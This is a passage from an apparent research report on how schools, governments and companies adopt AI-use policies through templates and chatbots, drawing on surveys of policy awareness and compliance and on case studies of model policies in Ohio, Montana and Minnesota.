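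Together, the Brazilian and American studies suggest that information from a trusted source can lead officials to adopt an inexpensive policy, but that the policy lasts longer when it fits work people already do. AI templates may therefore be easier to adopt than to carry out. A school board that votes on a packet of policy updates several times a year can add an AI policy with almost no change to its routine. An annual review of every AI product is new work, like a letter a city has never sent before. A district could easily adopt a template and then let its duties lapse without anyone intending to.

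An issuer could reduce this risk by attaching the new duties to existing ones. A district that already checks the privacy terms of new software could add two questions about AI to that check. Those questions would probably last longer than a separate AI committee. Nobody has shown this for AI policies, but it would be easy to test by sending districts different versions of the same template.

### When copying helps a group

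Adopters also learn from one another, and studies conflict on whether fast copying leaves a group worse off. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, fast sharing left groups stuck on mediocre solutions. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a similar, complex problem and saw one another's solutions through different networks. People did better on average when they shared solutions than when they worked alone, and networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones, even though the problem had features that researchers had expected to favor slow networks.

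Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, got the opposite result. They recruited 180 people with statistical training and ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same prediction problem for 15 rounds. In one group everyone was connected, and the software showed each person the group's four best solutions. In the other, each person saw only the solutions of four neighbors. The fully connected groups were well ahead after the first round, but the less connected groups found a better solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. The less connected groups also found the best possible solution in four trials, while the fully connected groups never found it.

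The difference may come from how people chose what to copy. Brackbill and Centola's software displayed the top scores prominently and returned participants to their old solution whenever a new attempt scored worse, so they behaved much like Lazer and Friedman's simulated solvers. In Mason and Watts's experiment, people were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that several others had already chosen, according to Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016).

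Barkoczi and Galesic simulated both habits of copying. When solvers copied the best performer they could see, slow networks did better on complex problems. Fast networks did better when solvers copied the most common solution, because the group settled on an answer more gradually and kept exploring. This reconciles the experiments fairly well, although nobody knows exactly what rules Mason and Watts's participants followed.

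The conformists in this simulation switched to the popular solution only if it scored higher than theirs, and otherwise tried a change of their own. School districts usually have no such score for an AI policy, so the result doesn't show that they can safely copy whatever policy is most common. Barkoczi and Galesic also simulated solvers who only copied. These solvers quickly settled on one solution and did poorly in the long run, because pure copiers can spread only what someone in the group already has.

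Collaboration may avoid this problem. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds it to this kind of simulation, letting solvers combine their different skills to find solutions that none would reach alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than solvers working independently. Where solvers mostly collaborated, the best-connected groups did best. By this reasoning, a coalition whose members draft and revise a policy together should benefit from many connections, while one whose members only download the policy may not. The GovAI Coalition has members of both kinds, so its size alone is a poor measure of how much they learn.

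### How rules on AI affect students and teachers

A policy's wording may influence whether people follow it. To study this, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 documents from 101 highly ranked American universities and identified nine common rules about students' use of generative AI. They then interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors, each of whom chose three or four of the rules to discuss.

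An AI system, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the passages that contained each rule. A researcher checked a sample of 342 labels and confirmed 331, but did not check for passages the system had missed, so some of the counts may be low. The table shows six of the nine rules.

| Rule | Universities, out of 101 | What interviewees described |
|---|---:|---|
| Ask the instructor before using AI | 101 | Fear of drawing attention; too many requests in large classes |
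| Students answer for errors in AI output | 98 | Students mostly accepted this, and several checked the output |
| Disclose AI use | 96 | Easy to write, but often too vague for instructors to judge |
| Don't share confidential data with AI | 92 | Few people chose to discuss it |
| Don't generate content with AI | 91 | Some students used it anyway when they expected no consequences |
| Passing off AI work as your own is dishonest | 77 | Some students expected harsher grading if they admitted using AI |

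Mehreen and colleagues conclude that wording can change how students behave. They say the rule about dishonesty can lead students to hide their AI use, while the rule about errors can encourage them to take responsibility and be open. One student said of the dishonesty rule, "I pretend not to use it." Another recalled an instructor who welcomed AI and asked only for correct citations, which made disclosure feel routine.

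These accounts are believable, but they are not evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers did not assign different wordings to different students. A student who hides AI use may be in a stricter course or may use AI more heavily, and either could matter more than the phrasing. The two rules also cover different things, who wrote the work and whether it is accurate, so a university can sensibly have both. The counts imply that at least 74 of the 101 universities do.

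A proper test would keep the rule the same and change only how it is worded. A university could randomly assign sections of a large course to one of two statements: "Tell us how you used AI so that we can give useful feedback" or "Failure to report AI use is academic misconduct". Both would require disclosure and carry the same penalty. Researchers would also need a record of actual use, perhaps from software that students agreed to install, because a rise in disclosure could mean either more honesty or more AI use.

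The interviews are more useful for finding practical problems that a drafter could miss. Despite the rule about asking permission, one student avoided asking for fear of learning that AI was banned while everyone else kept using it. An instructor pointed out that individual approval makes little sense in a class of 200. Both groups discussed the disclosure rule most. Students liked it partly because one sentence was enough, but some instructors found that too little to tell whether a student had used AI to fix commas or to write the argument.

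Employers' templates contain similar rules on authorship and disclosure. If accusatory wording does encourage concealment, one sentence in a widely used template could spread that problem to hundreds of companies, and changing the sentence could reduce it. Employees may react differently from students, though, because managers often care more about whether a report is correct than about who wrote it.

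The interviews are weakest on confidential data, the subject that most worries cities and companies. Only two instructors and five students chose to discuss the rule on it, and the study's summary chart lists no effects for that rule. This is because confidentiality matters less in coursework. A school counselor or payroll clerk handles far more sensitive information than a student writing an essay, and might have had much more to say.

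Standard wording could also help people who have to read the rules. The universities had a median of six documents each on students' use of AI, and different offices emphasized different rules. Mehreen and colleagues suggest a common form that would show what is allowed, what students must disclose and who decides. They cite a 2010 online study by Kelley and colleagues, in which standardized privacy notices made information easier to find. Instructors could still fill in the form differently, so a university would not have to impose one rule on every course.

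### Chatbots as drafters

Organizations may also end up with similar policies because they ask the same chatbots to write them. Experiments on other kinds of writing make this plausible. *Technohybridism*, a theoretical paper by Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), summarizes several of them. Padmakumar and He found that people's texts became less diverse in content when they wrote with a language model trained to follow instructions. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT to think of ideas produced more similar ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

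Doshi and Hauser's experiment is the closest parallel to the tradeoff with templates. When people writing short stories could get ideas from AI, readers rated each story as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Similarly, a chatbot could give each small town a better AI policy than its clerk would have written alone, but the towns' policies would be more similar and more likely to share mistakes.

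None of these experiments asked people to draft an organization's policy, so applying their results on stories to policies is a hypothesis. Liapis and Panagopoulos also note that most such studies cover single sessions or limited samples. Several people, including a lawyer, usually review a policy before a board votes on it, and their edits could restore some of the variety. A drafter can also tell the chatbot that the district has one school and no IT department, which a fixed template cannot take into account. Policies also have more subject matter in common than short stories do, so there may be less variety for a chatbot to remove.

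Organizations do use these models for official writing. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that, by late 2024, AI had helped produce about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Policies may differ from press releases, but TeachAI used chatbots to polish parts of a toolkit that several states then borrowed from. Chatbots were probably also trained on published templates, so a district that asks one for a new policy may get a paraphrase of an existing policy.

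If officials often draft policies with chatbots, copying between organizations will be harder to trace. Two policies could share an odd phrase because both drafters used the same model, even if neither had seen the other's text or a common template. Researchers could estimate how often chatbots produce the same phrases and omissions by asking several of them for policies many times and recording what recurs. They could then give those features less weight as evidence of copying.

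A better experiment would randomly assign staff from many organizations to draft an AI policy alone, with a template, or with a chatbot. Lawyers who did not know which method each person had used could rate the policies, and researchers could count how many shared the same serious omission. The experiment should also compare how the policies are revised, because chatbot users have no template issuer to send them corrections. If 500 towns get the same bad clause from a chatbot, nobody has a list of those towns, and a later version of the chatbot won't fix their existing policies.

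## Surveys of who has AI rules, who knows them and who follows them

A town can get an AI policy from a template or a chatbot in an afternoon, and its employees may never hear about it. Surveys could help show how often this leads to decoupling, but reports on AI rules often confuse four quantities: how many organizations have a written policy, how many people say one exists, how many understand it, and how many follow it.

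The main American surveys of 2025 and 2026 offer only indirect evidence of decoupling, because they didn't compare an organization's policy with what people in that organization do. Asking people whether they know a rule doesn't show whether they follow it. Suppose a school board bans typing students' names into a chatbot. One teacher has never heard of the ban but keeps names out anyway, from caution. Another knows about the ban and ignores it. A survey of awareness would flag the first teacher, even though the second is the one breaking the rule.

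### Organizations with a written policy

The highest figure for schools comes from CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, emailed a survey to people who run technology for school districts and got 607 responses between January 14 and March 1, 2026. Of those who responded, 79% reported some kind of guidelines on generative AI, up from 57% in 2025. But only 56% had an acceptable-use policy that covered generative AI, and 38% had a new policy written specifically for AI.

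SchoolCEO's *97% of School Leaders Have Experimented with AI* (2025) reports that 69% of its 130 respondents said their district had no formal AI policy yet. The sample is small and SchoolCEO has a software vendor behind it, but the figure is close to CoSN's. If 38% of CoSN's districts had a policy specific to AI, 62% did not. Most of the apparent conflict between the two surveys is about whether a paragraph added to an older computer policy counts as an AI policy.

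CoSN's growth figure is also approximate. CoSN noted an unusual change in who responded in 2025, including fewer leaders from rural districts and towns, which may explain some of the difference between the two years.

Most large companies seem to have written AI policies. *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the AAA-ICDR Institute, an arm of the American Arbitration Association, reports on a survey of 500 senior legal, technology and executive leaders at organizations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these organizations, 87% had formal AI governance principles or policies. A one-page statement of principles would count, even if it didn't specify which chatbots employees could use. The survey also left out small companies, which have the most reason to rely on a free template.

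Local government has no comparable national count. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Bringing AI to Main Street* (2025), a report on how AI could help local economies, notes a lack of standardized local data on AI adoption. It gives examples of individual policies but does not count them. One policy, in Tempe, Arizona, requires the city's AI systems to be evaluated twice a year. Google commissioned the report, which encourages local leaders to support AI adoption and describes several Google programs favorably.

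Two other surveys give rough figures that combine finished policies with unfinished ones, so they could include drafts that are never adopted. American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024) found that 53% of more than 200 local government IT executives were developing AI policies and frameworks, while 38% said their government was "not prepared at all" to use AI safely. Thomson Reuters' *Government Legal Department Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of government departments had an AI use policy or were developing one.

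Smaller governments appear to be further behind. Silva and colleagues surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Most had no policy on generative AI, though two-thirds used it for work at least monthly. The sample is small and self-selected, as the researchers point out, but few other surveys cover places of this size.

### People who say a policy exists

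Teachers report far fewer rules than technology leaders do. Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers from a nationally representative panel between February 9 and March 2, 2026, almost the same weeks as CoSN's survey. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that only 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI in any of ten work tasks. Another 48% had received only informal guidance, and 34% had received none. Gallup counted written policies and official guidance as formal, and conversations and shared norms as informal.

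The difference between 79% and 18% is not a measure of decoupling, because the two surveys asked about different things. CoSN asked whether a district had guidelines, while Gallup asked what guidance teachers had received about their own work. A district with a rule on student cheating but none on lesson planning would count as having guidelines in the CoSN survey, and its teachers could truthfully tell Gallup that they had no formal guidance.

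CoSN also counted districts while Gallup counted teachers, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. If nine districts had a policy and 20 teachers each, and a tenth had 820 teachers and no policy, 90% of the districts would have a policy but only 18% of the teachers would work under one. Real districts are unlikely to divide this sharply, and the difference in what was counted probably explains only part of the gap.

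Two surveys from spring 2025 show that question wording alone can produce large differences in results. The research organization RAND surveyed more than 16,000 students, parents and educators during that school year, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). By spring, 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy on AI use, and 34% of teachers reported a policy specifically on AI and academic integrity, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). Between April 30 and May 25, Esbenshade, Sarkar and colleagues asked 979 math and science teachers from a RAND panel different questions for *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (2025). Only 5% reported formal district guidelines, 42% described informal policies or policies in development,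 and 48% said there were none.

| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | January–March 2026 | Some AI guidelines | 79% |
| District technology leaders (CoSN) | January–March 2026 | A new policy specific to AI | 38% |
| Teachers (Ash and Senseman) | February–March 2026 | Formal guidance on at least one task | 18% |
| Principals (RAND, in eSchool News) | Spring 2025 | A policy on AI use | 45% |
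| Teachers (RAND, in eSchool News) | Spring 2025 | A policy on AI and academic integrity | 34% |
| Math and science teachers (Esbenshade and colleagues) | April–May 2025 | Formal district guidelines | 5% |

The 5% figure probably understates how common policies are. Esbenshade and colleagues describe it in one place as the share with formal guidelines and in another as the share with "well-formed and clear" ones. A teacher whose district had a formal but confusing policy might not have chosen that answer. Also, nearly half the sample taught elementary school, where districts may see less need for rules on chatbots.

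Some public employees are also unsure whether their department has AI rules. MissionSquare Research Institute, which studies the public workforce, had Morning Consult survey 2,000 state and local government employees online from January 3 to 6, 2025. Young's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (2025) reports that 35% said their department had policies that "prohibit or limit" the use of AI tools, 50% said it did not, and 15% weren't sure. An employee whose department had a policy encouraging AI could reasonably have answered no. About 28% said their employer had discussed guidelines on how or when to use AI. Since 42% of the sample worked in K-12 education, this is partly another survey of schools.

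Answers may also depend on how much attention respondents pay to AI. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) surveyed 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12 for the Center for Democracy and Technology. Parents who often had conversations with AI were more than twice as likely as those who never did to say their child's school had given students guidance on AI. Their schools may have offered more guidance, or these parents may have been more likely to notice an email about it.

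### People who understand the rules

People often cite an EdWeek Research Center survey first as evidence that staff are confused about AI rules. Langreo (2025) reported in *Schools' AI Policies Are Still Not Clear to Teachers and Students* that 60% of the 990 teachers, principals and district administrators surveyed disagreed that their district had made its AI policies clear to them. Respondents whose district had no policy could also disagree, so the result does not distinguish confusing rules from missing ones.

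Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, separated the two more carefully in *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Researchers at NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between April 30 and May 14, 2026. They asked, "Which of the following best describes your school's rules about AI use?"

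| Answer | Share |
|---|---:|
| AI use allowed, and the student understands the rules | 33% |
| AI use banned | 23% |
| The school doesn't seem to have any rules | 9% |
| Doesn't know or understand the rules, or isn't sure | 35% |

The last row combines students who knew they could use AI but didn't understand the rules, students who had heard that rules existed but didn't know them, and students who weren't sure. Some in the third group may attend schools without any rules. The 23% who reported a ban also gave a clear answer, so the 33% can't be taken as the total share who understand their school's rules.

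That 23% is hard to reconcile with CoSN's survey, in which only 1% of districts said they banned AI. A school can be stricter than its district, and a district may allow AI for teachers but not for students. Almost half of the districts in CoSN's survey said their approach depended on what the AI was used for. But some students have probably mistaken a blocked website or a rule against using AI on one essay for a general ban. Neither survey checked what the schools' policies said, so a student who confidently described the wrong rule would count as understanding the policy.

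Rules also vary within schools. In Common Sense Media's survey, 28% of teenagers said the rules differed a lot from teacher to teacher, while 52% said most of their teachers had similar ones. A student whose six teachers have three different rules on chatbots may say they don't understand the rules because the rules are inconsistent.

Survey results differ on whether anyone has explained the rules to students, partly because some questions are about teachers and others are about schools. In the same survey, 44% said a teacher had ever discussed in class when they should and should not use AI for schoolwork. Yet in Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), three-quarters of children said their school had discussed what they could and could not use AI for. That survey covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, who could have counted an assembly or a letter home.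 Laird and colleagues asked more specifically about training or information on AI. Of 1,030 high school students, only 22% said it had covered the school's policy on using AI for assignments, and 17% the punishment for breaking the rules.

A short quiz would measure understanding better than any of these questions. Researchers could ask students whether they may use a chatbot to correct the grammar in an essay, then compare the answers with the written policy and with what their teachers say.

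### People who follow the rules

The evidence on who follows AI rules is the weakest, because most surveys asked what people did without establishing which rule applied to them. Among the 665 teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found an AI tool blocked on a school network or device. Of those, 59% (about 26% of the 665) used a personal device instead, which suggests that blocking software often fails to keep students away from a tool. But a school that blocks ChatGPT on its laptops may have no rule against using it at home, so these students did not necessarily break a rule.

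An earlier Common Sense Media survey has the same problem. According to K-12 Dive, 46% of teenagers who used generative AI for school assignments in 2024 did so without their teacher's permission, 41% had permission and 12% weren't sure. The 46% broke a rule only if they needed permission.

Adults' answers are also hard to interpret. Most AI templates require someone to check what an AI tool produces. In Young's survey of public employees, 42% said staff reviewed AI-generated content always or most of the time, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Many of these employees worked in departments with no rule on review, so 28% isn't a rate of violations. It does suggest that a department adopting such a rule would often be asking staff to change their habits. In Silva and colleagues' survey, more than a quarter of respondents used free personal accounts for government work, which approved-tool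 rules are meant to stop, but most of those governments had no policy against it.

Executives come closest to admitting decoupling in the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey, where only 22% said their AI governance worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policies and practices. The 22% figure is notable because executives have reasons to flatter their own companies. Their answers about specific practices also fit this low figure. Only 33% had a clear process for escalating problems when an AI system went wrong, and 72% applied governance during development and testing, but only 44% monitored systems after launch.

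Even so, "effective governance" covers much more than whether employees follow an acceptable-use policy. A company can fail to monitor its customer-service chatbot even if its staff keep trade secrets out of ChatGPT. Senior leaders also may not know what their staff type into a chatbot at home. A better survey would ask employees anonymously about specific recent acts, such as pasting a client's contract into a chatbot, and compare their answers with their own company's policy.

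### Where the text came from

These surveys don't show whether organizations that borrowed a template do better or worse than those that wrote their own. The AAA-ICDR Institute found that 72% of the organizations it surveyed had sought outside guidance on AI governance or planned to, but that guidance could mean a consultant's advice on testing software, with no borrowed text. In CoSN's survey, between 55% and 69% of leaders favored nonbinding state guidance in each of seven areas, and no more than 18% wanted a formal requirement in any of them.

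Small governments seem to want live learning from peers as well as templates. Silva and colleagues report that respondents wanted help writing a use policy but ranked written guidance well below learning live from peers. A coalition that lets a borough official call another official who has tried the policy could therefore be more useful than a page of downloadable templates.

Future surveys could fill this gap at low cost. CoSN could ask each district whether its policy began as another organization's text, who wrote that text, and whether the district changed any of the rules. Asking teachers in the same districts Gallup-style questions would then show whether they know less about borrowed policies than about local ones.

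### Organizations with and without a policy

Some surveys compare people who have a policy with people who don't. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found greater time savings from AI in schools with an AI policy. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 69% of teachers with formal guidance on using AI to make student materials said the guidance encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. An administrator could easily conclude that adopting a policy would save teachers time.

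Schools with AI policies differ from other schools in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the policies save teachers time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all schools are well staffed. Their teachers save three hours a week with AI, and 80% of these schools have a policy. Teachers in the other half save one hour, and 20% of those schools have a policy. If the policy itself has no effect, teachers in schools with one will still save 2.6 hours on average, compared with 1.4 hours in schools without one, because more of the schools with policies are well staffed.

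Two surveys give good reason to suspect this kind of bias. According to RAND, 25% of principals in the lowest-poverty schools reported guidance on AI in the 2023–24 school year, compared with 13% in the highest-poverty schools. In 2026 Gallup still found that teachers in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely to receive guidance, though mostly informal guidance. Causation could also run the other way, if heavy use of AI prompts a school to write a policy. Teachers who use AI often may also be more likely to know that a policy exists, as the parents in Laird and colleagues' survey seemed to be.

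The same problem can make a good policy look harmful. Laird and colleagues found that 28% of teachers who used AI for many school purposes reported a large-scale data breach at their school, compared with 18% of those who used it for few or none. If schools that use AI heavily are also more likely to adopt policies, schools with policies could have more breaches even if the policies prevent some.

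A fairer test would survey teachers in the same schools before and after a policy takes effect, then compare the change with that in similar schools that adopt one later. Better still, a district could introduce the policy and its training in randomly chosen schools first. Ohio's July 2026 deadline allows a weaker test, which could compare its teachers with those in a neighboring state without a mandate.

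### Ceremony or delay

Low awareness has two main explanations. One is ceremonial adoption, in which a board approves an AI policy because responsible districts are expected to have one, then does little with it. The other is the normal delay between a vote and training. Teachers who have never heard of the policy give the same survey answer in both cases, so their answers don't distinguish the two explanations.

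For schools, delay probably explains a good deal. If CoSN's year-on-year figures are roughly right, more than a quarter of the districts with guidelines in early 2026 had adopted them within about the previous year. The share of districts with a new AI-specific policy doubled from 19% to 38%, so about half of those policies were equally recent. Many teachers could not yet have had a training day on them. In EdSurge's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026), Keith Krueger, CoSN's chief executive, called guidelines a foundational step and said there would never be enough training.

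Training has lagged behind districts' plans. Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, found that 60% of districts planned to have trained teachers on AI by the end of the 2023–24 school year. A later RAND survey, cited by Esbenshade and colleagues, found that only 48% had provided any training by fall 2024. A district could presumably say yes after training only a few volunteers, which may be why only 22% of math and science teachers reported district training the following spring. Laird and colleagues found a higher share among 806 teachers in grades 6 to 12: 48% had attended training that covered school policies on teachers' use of AI. Most who attended found it helpful.

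Other findings better fit the idea that AI policies are ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations that decouple to state their goals vaguely, and much of the guidance teachers receive is vague. Among teachers with any guidance on using AI to grade, 54% told Gallup that it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice. But administrators may have left the decision to teachers on purpose. In Diliberti and colleagues' interviews, district leaders said they had focused more on getting teachers to use AI than on writing rules for students, because they thought AI could make teachers' jobs easier. This looks more like setting priorities than indifference to AI.

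Large companies have a weaker excuse for delay. Only 6% of executives surveyed by the AAA-ICDR Institute chose adequate resources as what most separates effective AI governance from ineffective governance, while 68% chose collaboration among legal, technical and business teams. But 63% of companies that used AI extensively had a clear process for handling problems, compared with 3% of those with limited use. Governance may improve with experience, as the delay explanation predicts, or the companies that deployed AI widely may have been better run to begin with. These surveys can't show whether paper policies are more common in school districts than in companies, as Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests, because executives and teachers answered such different questions.

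Knowing how old each policy is would help separate the explanations. If delay is the cause, more people should know about a policy two years after adoption than after three months, whereas awareness should stay low if adoption was ceremonial. The one available comparison over time is only mildly encouraging. In 2024, 37% of teenagers were unsure whether their school had rules on AI. In 2026, 35% of students either were unsure whether rules existed or knew that they existed but not what they were, so the share comparable to the 2024 figure must be below 35%. The questions and age ranges differed, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

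Training may also be delayed much longer in poor districts. RAND projected from districts' own plans that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers on AI by fall 2025, but only about six in ten high-poverty districts, according to Education Week (2025). Districts had fallen behind on earlier plans, so even six in ten may have been optimistic. A board in one of the remaining districts might adopt a template intending to train its staff, and three years later its teachers could know no more about the policy than if the board had never meant to use it.

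## Case reports: following single templates from author to user

During the 2025–26 school year, school boards in Ohio, Montana and Minnesota could start from a model AI policy written for their state. Ohio's boards had to pass some AI policy by July 1, 2026, while boards in Montana and Minnesota could adopt the model, change it or ignore it. Board papers and local news help trace who wrote the models and what a handful of districts did with them, which the national surveys did not cover.

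### Ohio: a deadline and a text to meet it

*AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*, from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, reproduces the two paragraphs of the state budget, House Bill 96, that set out Ohio's requirement. The mandate covers charter and STEM schools as well as districts. The law does not list what a local policy must contain or require boards to send their policies to the state. The department had to write its model by the end of 2025 and announced it on December 30 (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025), which left boards six months to adopt a policy.

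The model policy draws on several earlier documents. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce says one foundation of the text is a February 2024 toolkit from aiEDU, an education nonprofit. Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, later convened a coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and officials, which in November 2024 listed seven things a local policy should include. The model policy repeats some of that list almost word for word. For example, the coalition wanted guidelines for the ethical "design" of AI, and the model policy commits each district to safe and responsible design, although school districts seldom design AI.

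The department took its definition of generative AI from rule 3342-3-01.8 of the Ohio Administrative Code, Kent State University's policy on student cheating. The definition excludes autocomplete and grammar suggestions. That makes sense for judging an essay but less for protecting data, since a grammar checker may send a counselor's notes to an outside company. The model policy's privacy section covers AI tools more broadly, so the exclusion probably does little harm there.

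*Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), an article by the law firm KJK, says that adopting the state's text verbatim is enough to meet the law but not to make a district safe. Columbus City Schools adopted a policy on March 31, well before the deadline. According to KJK, the district steers staff to Microsoft Copilot and has no agreement that would let them use the consumer version of ChatGPT with student data. The policy has the same number, 7540.09, as Neola's AI policy, so Columbus may have started from Neola's text instead of the state's.

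Beaver Local, a district near Lisbon, was still working on its policies in June. Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the technology director was developing them with ACCESS, which provides technology services to schools in the area. The article also said that state law requires districts to adopt "a model policy". The law requires only a policy, but a board member who relied on the article could have thought the district had no choice about the text.

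In August, as classes resumed, WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) reported that districts had to customize their own guidelines or adopt the state's. Boards don't have to report which they chose, so a researcher would have to collect the policies district by district to count how many did each.

WHIO's headline is wrong about Ohio being first. In 2024 Tennessee passed a law requiring local school boards and charter schools to adopt policies on AI in teaching and assignments. KJK and Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is The First State* made the same mistake. A year before WHIO's story, Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) more carefully called Ohio "one of the first states". Idaho has since also made AI policies mandatory, and its districts will have to adopt a board-approved policy, according to *Idaho just made AI policy mandatory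 for schools*.

### What a verbatim copy leaves out

Districts that copied the Ohio model probably share the gaps that KJK lists in it. The most serious gap concerns special education. In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), a federal appeals court whose decisions bind Ohio agreed with a dyslexic student that his school had denied him the education that federal law guarantees. He had graduated with a 3.4 average but could not read. To write a paper, he would dictate a topic, have a program like ChatGPT write the text, and then run the result through Grammarly. The court found that these and other accommodations hid his disability without teaching him to read.

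KJK wants every district to write that distinction into its AI policy. The state's model puts a special education representative on a working group and suggests that districts review their special education policies, but it has no guidance to help teachers recognize when an AI tool has started doing a student's learning for them. Although the court's ruling binds districts whatever their policies contain, without that guidance teachers in districts that copied the model have one less chance to notice the problem.

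The model is also weak on fake explicit images of students. It bans using AI for bullying and harassment, but its specific advice on such images comes after the last numbered section. There the department refers districts to another template, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, and to Braden's Law, an Ohio statute on sexual extortion. A board that copied only the numbered sections would omit both references. KJK notes that Braden's Law has no AI provisions. The federal Take It Down Act does cover AI-generated intimate images, but the model doesn't mention it, although it became law seven months before the department published the model.

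KJK sells policy reviews to school districts, so it has a financial reason to make the state's text look risky, but the omissions it describes are easy to confirm by reading the model policy. It is less clear that local drafting would have avoided them, since a small district writing alone in 30 days might well have missed *William A.* too.

### Montana: boards with no deadline

Montana school districts received AI advice from several organizations. In October 2025 Susie Hedalen, the state superintendent, released AI guidance developed with the Montana Digital Academy, a public provider of online courses. According to *Does Your Montana District Need a Formal AI Policy Yet?*, the Montana School Boards Association released policy language that boards could adapt, written broadly so that new product features would not make it obsolete. The Montana Board of Public Education's *AI in Education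 Resolution* (2026) then encouraged but did not require districts to use the state's guidelines.

GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) reported in June that Missoula, Florence and Stevensville were still considering how much of the association's "boilerplate" to adopt and modify. The template had been available for about eight months by then.

The draft from Missoula's school district, which is separate from the county government discussed earlier, bars staff from entering student names, grades or other identifying information into AI tools. It also lets administrators require people to disclose AI use. *Idaho just made AI policy mandatory for schools* describes the draft but does not compare it with the association's wording. Either rule could be Missoula's addition or the association's own text, so neither should be counted as evidence of local drafting.

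Stevensville is a better example of local work because its superintendent, Jon Konen, described the process. He told the Frontier Learning Lab, in *Beyond the Book*, that the district considered several new AI policies, then postponed them and set up a task force. Sixteen staff members, several parents and two students together read a book about AI in schools. The group then moved on to "guardrails" for students, staff and families, and will propose an official policy to the district. It plans to keep meeting every month.

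Konen advises other districts to wait before writing strict rules, because the rules would need routine changes. In its introduction to the same article, the lab gives nearly the opposite advice: "It's not too late, but don't wait." Both have a point. A policy that people understand may last longer, but a policy due next year won't help a teacher who pastes a student's file into a chatbot this month. Stevensville's interim guardrails are a sensible compromise if they cover student data from the start.

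Even this local process had outside help. The Frontier Learning Lab joined the task force's meetings by video at no charge, and Konen credits the Montana Digital Academy, which also worked on the state's guidance and the association's language. According to *Idaho just made AI policy mandatory for schools*, the task force did its own research and recommended wording broad enough to survive changes in technology. The association had aimed for the same breadth. Stevensville may have reached this conclusion independently or got it from advisers who had helped with the template.

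Montana districts also borrow from one another. Helena Public Schools' *HPS AI Suggestions* (2025) lists among its sources a planning guide from the Digital Academy and guidance from Great Falls, another Montana district. Researchers who looked only for the association's text in Helena would miss both.

Comparing Ohio and Montana roughly shows the effect of a deadline. In June 2026 Beaver Local and Missoula were both still working on a policy, but Beaver Local had only days left to meet Ohio's deadline. Ohio's mandate probably put a policy into many manuals that would otherwise lack one. It is unknown whether Montana's slower boards ended up with better rules, or how many Montana boards never took up the subject.

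### Minnesota: one model, six versions

The Minnesota School Boards Association released its model policy, number 625, in February 2026. Papers from six districts show almost everything a board can do with a template.

Lakeview's version opens with the association's paragraphs unchanged under a new masthead. Owatonna's replaces "the school district" with the district's name. In both, the adoption date was blank. A third district's policy, by contrast, keeps the association's number and title but adds a subtitle, "A Governance Framework for Responsible Innovation in Public Education", and opens with different prose. A count of adopters based on a search for "625 Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence" would treat all three the same.

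Independent School District No. 622 drafted its text around its existing policies. The section on student data refers to the district's privacy policy, and the district also warns that AI does not let individual teachers change the core curriculum outside the usual process.

The Burnsville-Eagan-Savage district (ISD191) gave the clearest reasons for editing. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in ISD191*, a presentation to the board, technology staff members Gorton and Salmela (2026) described the model as a "massive, standalone document" for districts just starting out. ISD191 already had a process for vetting digital products, a student handbook with rules on AI, and an AI committee dating from fall 2024. Gorton and Salmela proposed keeping the model's definitions, its rule that people start and finish any work done with AI, and its requirements for training and for communicating with families.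 They would replace most of its sections on equity, discipline and personal data with references to existing policies.

Gorton and Salmela also objected that the model requires a board vote for minor operational changes. The criticism is fair, because under the model the board must approve both the district's AI plan and its procedures. Gorton and Salmela instead put the details in a staff guide, which is easier to update but also easier to change without parents noticing. The association's drafters may have wanted to prevent such unnoticed changes.

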